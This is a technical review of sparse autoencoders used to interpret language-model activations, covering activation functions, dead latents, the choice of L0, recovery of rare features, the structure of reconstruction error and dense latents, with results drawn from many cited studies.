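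*Jumping Ahead* compares JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, replacing the model's activations with JumpReLU reconstructions harmed its predictions less than using gated reconstructions, and about as much as using TopK reconstructions or slightly less. Five people rated 405 latents and found the three types similarly interpretable. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

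The shape of the activation function also affects how accurately an SAE reconstructs its input. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed activation functions of trained ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with a curve that training could reshape, which added only 20 numbers to each SAE. After further training at the same L0, reconstruction improved for all three types on three language models. The further training also updated the other weights, but a control with the curve frozen showed that the curve produced most of the improvement over ReLU.

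### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating on any input. Researchers call these latents dead, using criteria such as no activation in 10 million tokens. An inactive latent usually gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so one that never activates cannot improve. TopK makes this worse because a latent's value must be among the k largest for it to activate.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They also cite an SAE from Anthropic with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million remained alive. Dead latents waste computation and make the SAE's usable dictionary smaller than its total number of latents.

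"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" uses two methods to reduce the number of dead latents, which are latents that have stopped activating. The first is to start training with matching encoder and decoder directions, so each latent initially responds to the direction it adds. The second is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to predict the current reconstruction error. This gives them a gradient and trains them on the part of the activation that live latents miss. In the paper's largest SAE, which has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, only 7% of latents were dead. An older method, resampling, periodically gives dead latents new starting weights. The JumpReLU training that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use adds a small penalty that raises the pre-activations of dead latents toward their thresholds.

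### When the encoder misses a feature in the dictionary

The selection rule assumed directions at right angles. When directions overlap, finding the best few latents for an input is a hard search problem, because the value of each latent depends on which others are active. An SAE's encoder computes all pre-activations in one step, without searching.

For example, suppose three latents have the directions (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0.96, 0, 0.28). An activation contains the first two at strength 1, so it equals (1.6, 0, 0). If the encoder uses the same directions without biases, the pre-activations are 1.28, 1.28 and 1.54. With k = 2, the encoder keeps the third latent, whose feature is absent, and drops one of the first two, even though those two together could have reconstructed the activation perfectly.

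Encoder directions that differ from the decoder's would solve the problem in this example. But no linear encoder can cancel every overlap when there are more latents than dimensions. The resulting loss is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines whether better encoding can reduce it.

Finding a feature's direction in the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the code detects the feature. Bal matched each of the 22 features represented by the artificial network with the closest dictionary direction. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 had a close match whose latent was never active when the feature was present, compared with 17 in a degraded SAE. Some of these matches were almost perfect.

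Some of the failures came from pairs of features that point in opposite directions, as in the networks of Elhage and colleagues. Bal's matching ignored sign, so one direction could match both features. But a latent can't be negative, so it can detect only one of them. The rest came from TopK competition, in which other latents filled the available places. Bal also tested 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 had a close match, and one of those failed in the same way. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

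### Why L0 is not a free choice

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a wrong L0 changes the directions that the SAE learns, as well as the number of latents it uses. Researchers often treat L0 as a matter of preference, allowing more active latents for a better reconstruction or fewer for a simpler code. This assumes that the dictionary stays roughly the same at either setting.

A toy case with two features, "rain" and "wind", shows why. Each has strength 1 when present, and their directions are at right angles. The SAE has two latents, but only one may be active at a time. A clean dictionary has one latent for each feature. A mixed dictionary keeps the wind latent but turns the rain latent halfway toward wind. The squared errors are:

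| Input | Share of inputs | Clean dictionary | Mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 20% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wind only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Rain and wind | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The mixed dictionary is wrong because it has no latent for rain alone, but at an L0 of 1 it has a quarter of the clean dictionary's error, so training would favor it. If both latents could be active when needed, the clean dictionary would have no error, while the mixed one would still have 0.1. That would require an L0 of 1.2, the average number of features present in this example.

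Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in trained SAEs. They created artificial activations from 50 features, with 11 present on average, and trained BatchTopK SAEs at different values of L0. With L0 at 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. At 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training recovered the true features, but starting too low left many latents wrong.

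In a smaller test with five features, they started an SAE from the correct dictionary and set L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved it away from the correct solution. The latents for the other features gained some of one feature's direction if that feature tended to occur with them, and a negative amount if it tended to be absent when the others were present. They suggest that, in a language model, a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of Harry Potter.

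They also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, but the proof does not fully explain these results. It requires only that features sometimes occur together. Uncorrelated features also do, yet the results show no mixing at zero correlation. Since feature strengths are positive, the proof also implies positive mixing, not the negative mixing they found. The proof covers a simplified SAE with no biases and the same directions in encoder and decoder, which may account for the differences.

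Bal's experiment shows that an SAE with too high an L0 can also reconstruct its inputs well without learning the right features. Each input contained about one of the 22 represented features on average. A TopK SAE with k = 13 had a reconstruction error of 0.0003, but only 11% of the features had a close match in its dictionary. With k = 4, the error was 34 times higher, but every feature had a match. In this setting, then, setting k moderately above the number of active features did not harm the learned directions.

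These results weaken the case for the usual practice of ranking SAEs by reconstruction error at equal L0. If that L0 is too low, a dictionary that mixes features can rank above a correct one. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs do better in such comparisons because they reconstruct well, but this does not guarantee that their directions match the model's features.

For real language models, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average overlap between dictionary directions, because a feature that leaks into many latents makes their directions more alike. In the artificial data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of over 100 tasks, probes that used only a few latents also did best near an L0 of 200.

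Most public SAEs that they checked had an L0 below 100. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they recommend an L0 of 200 to 250, while the Gemma Scope SAE for that layer has about 80. But that SAE has half as many latents as theirs, and narrower dictionaries should need a lower L0. The overlap measure is also better at detecting an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one, since in one Gemma layer it barely changed over a wide range of L0 values.

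There may not be a single best L0. Some latents seemed to mix features less at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed to mix them more. BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents, so it can't suit both groups. JumpReLU can adjust each latent's threshold separately, which may explain why its latents remained much more useful for probing at high L0.

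## Why rare and weak features are left out

A feature can appear in the code only if some latent in the dictionary has roughly its direction. If such a latent exists, the selection rule determines whether it is active on a given input. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and a language model probably represents more features than that, so training also determines which features get a latent. This depends on how often a feature occurs and how strong it is.

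### What a latent saves

Suppose the features' directions are at right angles, and one feature is present on a share p of tokens with strength a. Without a latent, it adds a² to the squared error on each of those tokens. Giving it a latent therefore saves, on an average token, about

p × (mean of a² when the feature is present).

The true saving is slightly smaller, because the decoder bias can already supply the feature's average value and the sparsity penalty charges for each active latent. Here are four invented features:

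| Feature | Share of tokens | Strength | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, weak | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Uncommon, strong | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Uncommon, weak | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Very rare, very strong | 1 in a million | 10 | 0.0001 |

An SAE with only two latents does best by covering the first two features. Covering the first reduces reconstruction error 1,000 times as much as covering the last, even though the last is ten times stronger. The last would need a strength of about 316 to match the first. It would easily pass the thresholds in the earlier examples on the one token in a million where it occurs, but no latent has its direction. Leaving it out loses less than 0.1% of the variance, so the loss would barely show in explained variance.

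Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider the case where all features have strength 1. Each latent then reduces the expected loss by p(1 − λ), where p is how often its feature is active and λ is the penalty for an active latent, so an SAE with N latents covers the N most frequent features. They assume that features are at right angles and that each latent serves only one feature, but acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

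A feature with more than one dimension can take up many latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on artificial points around a circle, the loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents, each covering a shorter arc. If these reductions in loss shrink slowly enough, adding another latent for a common circle lowers the total loss more than adding the first latent for a rare feature. When they simulated a case in which the most frequent feature behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. Nobody knows whether this happens in language models. When the artificial points also varied in distance from the center, extra latents soon stopped helping.

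### Frequency and coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that a concept's frequency clearly affected whether an SAE covered it. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. To check whether an SAE covered a concept, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model explained each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

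Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The same pattern held for cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its cutoff was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to cover a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

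The savings argument implies such a cutoff if concepts follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If N latents go to the N most frequent concepts, the rarest one covered has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law only as speculation, and they compared concepts by frequency, not strength.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but a search of the largest SAE found latents for only about 60% of them. Combinations of latents may still carry information about the others, just as latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. The search also covered only the five most active latents, so it could have missed some that exist.

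### A test with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from a known list of features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features, and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with strengths mostly near 1. In one version, every feature was present on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, feature frequencies had a long tail, from about 6% to about 3 in a million.

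Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so there was room for every feature. Korznikov and colleagues compared each feature with the closest direction in the dictionary, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. In the equal-frequency version, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 for BatchTopK.

| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
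|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three SAEs that failed explained about 67% of the variance. With long-tailed frequencies, all four explained about 71%, so explained variance did not distinguish the SAE that found 43% of the features from those that found less than a tenth. In practice, 71% would not have seemed low, since the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%.

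In the long-tailed version, the recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. Competition for latents cannot fully explain this, because there were enough latents for all 3,200 features. A feature that appears three times in a million inputs also has little effect on the training loss, so training does little to move a latent toward it. Rarity cannot explain why three of the four SAEs failed in the equal-frequency version. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves fewer other solutions for training to find.

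### Was the test too crowded?

The artificial features overlapped heavily. Suppose all strengths are 1 and the encoder uses exactly the right directions. Interference from the 20 active features would typically shift a latent's pre-activation up or down by about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then look stronger than a typical feature that is present. An SAE's one-step encoder has little chance of correctly picking out the features that are present.

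The formula that Garg and colleagues use for the best possible readout, k log(m/k), also suggests a tight fit. For 20 active features out of 3,200, it gives about 101 dimensions, and the experiment had 100. Because the formula leaves out a constant factor, this shows only that the setting is near the limit, and it could be on either side.

In the less crowded *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. The same formula gives about 210 dimensions, and practically no absent feature would look as strong as a typical active one. A feature's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15, compared with about 0.36 for random directions in the crowded test. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have the benchmark's level of overlap if it represented a billion features. The benchmark's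 features also have correlations, hierarchies and long-tailed frequencies.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test on this benchmark. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between a feature and its closest match was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other three. With 20 active latents, it was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. Explained variance ranged from 77% to 95%. So good reconstruction with poor recovery also occurs outside the crowded setting. But neither 20 nor 100 matches the true L0 of 34, and a wrong L0 alone can mix features together.

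The ranking of SAE types is less certain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types on the benchmark, not including TopK, and found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best. Matryoshka came last in the other group's runs, but the groups used different training settings and scores. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on real activations and found no special advantage for TopK. They call its success in the first test an artifact of the simplified setup.

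They also argue that realistic correlations between features would only make recovery harder. That may be true, but real models have many more dimensions, which makes recovery easier. The crowded test is good evidence that an SAE can explain about 70% of the variance while missing most features, but poor evidence of what share an SAE on a language model misses.

### The recovery principle

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that a dictionary with too few latents can still learn true features. The proof assumes that every activation is an exact sum of K features, and that the feature directions are distinct enough for the activation to determine which features are in the sum. It also assumes that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that all features vary over a similar range of strengths.

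Now take an SAE with m latents, at most K of them active at once, whose average error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. According to the theorem, which they call the recovery principle, it recovers every feature whose frequency p satisfies

p ≥ C × T(m).

T(m) is the combined frequency of all but the m most frequent features, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Adding latents makes T(m) smaller, so the guarantee extends to rarer features.

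For example, suppose the ith most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i². The features after the 100th are then about as frequent in total as the 10th alone. If C were 1, a dictionary with 100 latents would be guaranteed to recover the first 10 features, and one with 10,000 latents would be guaranteed to recover the first 100. This guarantee is much weaker than one feature per latent, but it does not require the features to be at right angles. In simulations with 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 8 active features, Peng and colleagues found that TopK SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

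They compare a dictionary to a vocabulary to explain why true features work better than invented combinations. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could invent the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word on most days, but describing a tree in a field takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". As with rain and wind, separate words do better only if a description may use enough of them, so the theorem requires the right number of active latents.

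The theorem is consistent with the crowded test, where even a full-sized dictionary missed most features, because it applies only to SAEs near the lowest possible error. The SAEs that failed left about 30% of the variance unexplained, while the correct dictionary could have reconstructed those activations almost perfectly. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a good solution.

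Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that an SAE recovers every feature either. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occurred only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet none recovered the full dictionary. Their codes had roughly ten times as many active latents as the data had active features, so they also fell outside the theorem's conditions.

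Some researchers already use the recovery principle as a working assumption. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that SAEs with 4,096 latents learn roughly the first 4,096 features of *SynthSAEBench* and treats the other 12,288 as outside the dictionary.

### Three predictions and their tests

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

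- Many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% for one model and 69% for the other had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. More frequent features were more likely to persist.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both. Between pairs of training sets, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For the directions that PCA finds, the figure was at most 15% and usually about 1%.
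- Large SAEs should have latents for both broad and narrow features, such as words starting with "a" and words starting with "ab". Across word prefixes, places and species, latents detected features at every level best, on average, in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes, which researchers call feature splitting, and returned in larger SAEs.

These results count against the view that a larger dictionary replaces every feature with narrower ones, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem. Because C is unknown, we cannot use the theory to predict how many features should match, so it would have been hard for the first two tests to refute it. A match between two SAEs also shows that training is consistent, but not that the language model uses the shared feature. The researchers suggest testing residual streams next.

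Scores on the third test can also rise because a larger dictionary offers more latents to choose from. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labeled concepts in images and found that scores rose steadily with dictionary size even for untrained SAEs. Peng and colleagues chose the best latent on one set of examples and scored it on another, which corrects for latents that fit the first set by chance. But a larger random dictionary is also more likely to contain a direction that really correlates with a given concept.

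All of these experiments vary how often features occur much more than how strong they are, so the evidence that SAEs leave out rare features is better than the evidence that they leave out weak ones. The main support for the claim about weak features is the savings argument and the selection rule.

### Inputs unlike the training data

In the savings argument, p is a feature's frequency in the SAE's training data. A feature that is common in the text a researcher wants to study may have no latent if it was rare in that training data. Templeton and colleagues could not separate this effect from the effect of the feature's frequency in the language model's training data, because they trained the SAE and the language model on very similar data.

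Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used typos to study unfamiliar inputs. They trained a small GPT-2 model on simple stories without typos, and trained SAEs on its activations for those stories. When every word had a typo, the number of different latents active over a text rose by nearly 30%. Unfamiliar inputs often had larger reconstruction errors too. They used SAEs with an L1 penalty because TopK fixes the number of active latents, so any extra difficulty would appear as reconstruction error.

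Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra latents as spurious concepts that the model itself infers from the typos. The SAE's dictionary could also be responsible, because if no latent has the direction that a typo produces, the SAE has to approximate that direction with several latents. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because typos were new to both the model and the SAE. Suresh and colleagues also found more active latents in Llama 3.1 8B when they added typos to exam questions. Typos in 5% of the words lowered that model's accuracy from 67% to 51%, so its own processing had clearly changed.

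The first *Gemma Scope* SAEs for chat-tuned models were trained on activations from those models, but the text was ordinary pretraining data formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether training on this text had left out features specific to chat. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Probes that used a few SAE latents did worse than probes on the full activations.

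Training the existing SAEs further on chat data closed about half of this gap, and training new ones only on chat data worked about equally well, so the original training data accounted for part of the problem. Smith and colleagues also tried giving some latents new random weights, in case those latents already represented other features, and adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE's data, repeatedly in some runs. Neither made a clear difference. If the rarity of such prompts had been the only obstacle, repeating them should have helped, although random variation between training runs could have hidden a small improvement.

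Newer SAEs can have the same mismatch. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* covers chat-tuned Qwen3 models, but He and colleagues trained the SAEs on educational web pages and measured reconstruction on held-out pages of the same kind. The resulting scores may overstate how well the SAEs reconstruct activations from conversations.

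## What the reconstruction error contains

Experiments suggest that some of an SAE's reconstruction error comes from sources other than features without a latent. If those features were the only source, enlarging the dictionary would eventually eliminate the error. Much of the error, which researchers often call "dark matter", is predictable.

### The error floor

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measures how the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 changes with the number of latents, n, when each SAE trains to convergence. The error falls as a power law, but the curve fits much better with a constant added:

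error = A n⁻ᵇ + e.

As n grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the error approaches e, the floor. With k = 32 active latents, the paper's fitted formula gives these shares of unexplained variance:

| Latents | Part that shrinks | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| 131,072 | 22% | 20% | 42% |
| 16.8 million | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The last row is an extrapolation because Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train an SAE of that size to convergence. Allowing more active latents lowers the floor only slightly, to 18% at k = 128.

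They had not expected a floor, since a large enough SAE could have a latent for every possible activation. They hypothesized that activations contain some components with much less structure than others. To test the extreme case, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise and found an exponent b of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar dimension. Ten times as many latents reduce the error by 45% with an exponent of 0.26 but by only 9% with an exponent of 0.04, which would be hard to distinguish from a floor over the range of sizes that anyone can train.

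The constant e therefore describes a curve fitted to existing SAEs. Shi and colleagues point out that it is not a proven limit on what any method could recover, and nobody has derived it from superposition. Unstructured noise is one candidate explanation. Another is that SAEs can use many latents to represent one multi-dimensional feature, as Michaud and colleagues show, which would also slow the decline.

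### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues examined the errors of 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They used 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and left out the first 200 tokens of each, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

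The first regression predicts the size of the error. For an activation x with error vector r, it looks for a single direction a such that

‖r‖² ≈ a · x.

This explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared norm, with weaker results in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token, the length of the activation or the number of active latents, did worse in all but the first few layers.

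The second regression predicts the error vector itself, using a matrix B:

r ≈ Bx.

Here R² ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. Shi and colleagues caution that these figures are averages over the vector's dimensions. Dimensions with little variance count as much as those with a lot, so an R² of 50% does not mean that the regression explains half of the total error.

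Shrinkage alone does not explain this result. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, and a linear map could easily predict the missing length. If the map predicted only that, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

The regression splits the error into two parts:

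linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = r − Bx.

A third quantity, FVU_nonlinear, is the share of the activations' variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear error back to the reconstruction.

For example, suppose activations can contain a rain feature and an animals feature, whose directions are at right angles. The SAE has a latent for rain with a threshold of 1 and no latent for animals. The error in the animals direction always equals the strength of the animals feature, so a linear map predicts it perfectly. In the rain direction, the error is 0 when the rain feature is absent, 0.8 when its strength is 0.8, and 0 when its strength is 5. No linear function fits all three cases, so some of this error is nonlinear.

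### Larger SAEs fail on the same tokens

At a fixed L0, FVU_nonlinear stayed roughly constant as the number of latents increased, in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The larger SAEs had lower total error only because their linear error was lower. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues checked, nonlinear error fell somewhat as SAE size increased, but few SAEs were available for those layers.

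For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, their fitted curve for the total error is

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 n⁻⁰·³¹⁷.

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. In the SAE with 16,384 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size, roughly 15 or 16 percentage points each. If the nonlinear error stays at that level, it accounts for most of the 18.6% floor. The remaining 3 points or so would be linear error that making the SAE larger would not remove. This split is rough and assumes that both trends continue beyond the largest SAEs tested.

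A small SAE's errors can also be used to predict a larger SAE's errors. Engels and colleagues multiplied the small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant to predict the larger SAE's squared error on the same token. This worked well, though less well the more the two SAEs differed in size. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error mostly shrank as the SAEs grew, while the nonlinear error on each token hardly changed. A researcher can therefore train a small SAE to find the tokens that a large one will reconstruct badly.

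### From measurement to explanation

Apart from the extrapolated floor, these results are measurements. To explain them, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, meaning anything that a few directions cannot represent. The error then has three possible sources:

- **Absent features** have no latent in the dictionary.
- **The dense component** is beyond what a sparse code can express.
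- **Introduced error** comes from features that do have a latent, when the SAE gives them the wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction.

Absent features would explain why the size of the error is so predictable. Suppose two absent features have directions at right angles to each other and to everything else, and strengths of 3 and 2 whenever they occur. A probe that weights these directions by 3 and 2 gives 9 if only the first feature occurs, 4 if only the second does, and 13 if both do, which equals the squared norm of the error in each case. If the strengths vary or the directions overlap, the prediction is only approximate.

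A linear map can also extract the absent features, as it did with the animals feature. Larger SAEs have fewer absent features, which would explain why a smaller share of their error is predictable. Introduced error depends on the nonlinear encoder, so we have no reason to expect a linear map to predict it. Engels and colleagues infer that linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense component, and that nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

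The inference is weakest where features overlap. Under superposition, the absent features cannot all be orthogonal to the learned ones. A linear map then recovers only part of them, and the rest counts as nonlinear error. So even if the assumed model is right, nonlinear error is only an upper bound on introduced error.

They tested the split on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions, whose features were all known. They hid some latents to imitate absent features and added noise to imitate the other two sources. The estimated dense component correlated at 0.98 with the amount of dense noise, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the corresponding noise. But the method failed on activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even without noise, when absent features were the only source of error, it attributed some of the error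 to the nonlinear part. The explanation therefore works only if a model's real features are arranged more like an SAE's dictionary than like random directions.

### Testing the two parts separately

If nonlinear error contains fewer of the features missing from the original SAE than linear error does, a new SAE should have more trouble finding features in it. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error of the same Gemma 2 9B SAE, whose two errors were about equal in size. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. They also had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations for 1,000 latents from each new SAE and use them to predict where the latents were active. The latents from the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher.

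Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small for parts that are supposed to differ in kind. The SAE trained on nonlinear error explained 41% of that error's variance, and its latents were nearly as interpretable as those of the SAE trained on linear error. These results are more consistent with a mixture of sources than with a clean division between the two parts.

Nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part, perhaps slightly more for the linear part.

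*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) separately supports the absent-feature explanation. It compares Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained on clinical text. A narrow subject has fewer features, so a dictionary of a given size should miss fewer of them. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of it.

### What a better encoder recovers

Some introduced error could come from the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that this gap can remain even when a slower method could find the right code. To see how much the gap matters in practice, one can use inference-time optimization, which keeps a trained SAE's dictionary but replaces its encoder with a separate search for the best code for each activation.

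Engels and colleagues did this with gradient pursuit. The algorithm picks the latent whose direction best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, adjusts the values of all the latents chosen so far, and repeats. They stopped it once it had chosen as many latents as the original encoder had used for that activation. The total unexplained variance fell by only 3–5%, and FVU_nonlinear barely changed. They suspect that the search mostly corrected easy errors such as shrinkage.

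Gradient pursuit adds latents one at a time, so it can miss the best combination. In the earlier example of three overlapping directions, it would begin with the same absent feature that the SAE's encoder wrongly detected. A better search might recover more than 3–5%, so this experiment does not rule out a larger encoder error.

An experiment with known features suggests that the problem is the dictionary instead. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replaced the SAE's encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that adjusts all the latents together over many small steps. They tested whether it identified the right features in combinations that had not occurred in training. It was almost always right with the true dictionary, but fell short of that accuracy with the SAE's learned dictionary because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong.

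Wrong directions would also explain why gradient pursuit left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, since no choice of latents can fully compensate for them. This link is an inference, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how well the code identified features, while Engels and colleagues measured reconstruction. SAE training also has no easy replacement. A classical method that alternates between searching for codes and updating the dictionary learned better directions when there were few features, but it too failed when there were many.

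Some of the information missing from an SAE's reconstruction is available elsewhere in the model. Engels and colleagues used the outputs of SAEs on earlier components to predict the errors of the SAE at layer 20. These outputs predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, depending on the component. This could help researchers who trace computations across layers.

### Dense components

A sparse code is efficient for properties that are usually absent. A property that is present on almost every token, such as position in the text, needs an active latent almost every time. If it can be positive or negative, it needs two latents, because a latent's value cannot fall below zero.

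An SAE can easily lose many weak dense components. Suppose an activation has 100 of them, at right angles to each other, each with a strength of 0.3. If the penalty is 1 per active latent, none is worth including, because each would reduce the squared error by only 0.09. Together they add 9 to the squared error, as much as a single feature of strength 3, which the SAE would keep. Since the SAE drops these components on every token, the resulting error is linear, and a larger dictionary does not help.

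Strong dense components do get latents. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequently active latents both tracked position. One was active on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other on about 35%, more strongly earlier. Both seemed to stop activating too soon, probably because TopK zeroed them when their values were low.

In Gemma 2 2B, frequently active latents reflect something dense in the model's activations and are not just accidents of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took the latents active on more than 10% of tokens, removed the subspace spanned by their directions from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense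 latents appeared as before.

Most of the densest latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues had seen such pairs too and guessed that they were a failure of optimization, with one latent canceling the other's mistakes. Sun and colleagues argue that each pair represents a single line, with one latent for each end. They identified several kinds of dense latent:

- Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
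- Some follow the current topic, so their meaning changes from text to text.
- Some affect how uncertain the model's next prediction is.
- Some promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- Some distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.

More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. The retraining experiment shows that the dense subspace is real, but not that each latent in it corresponds to one feature.

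### How massive activations hide the error

One dense component can be so large that it distorts the score for everything else. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first. Attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens, defaults to these tokens when no other token is more relevant.

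Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the consequences in the middle layers of ten models. The first principal component alone accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If w is its share, the total unexplained variance is

FVU = w × FVU_first + (1 − w) × FVU_rest.

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and FVU_rest is approximately FVU/(1 − w). In Qwen 2.5 7B, everything outside the first component made up about 0.11% of the variance. The SAE left 33% of that remainder unexplained, but this was only about 0.04% of the total variance, so its explained variance was 99.96%.

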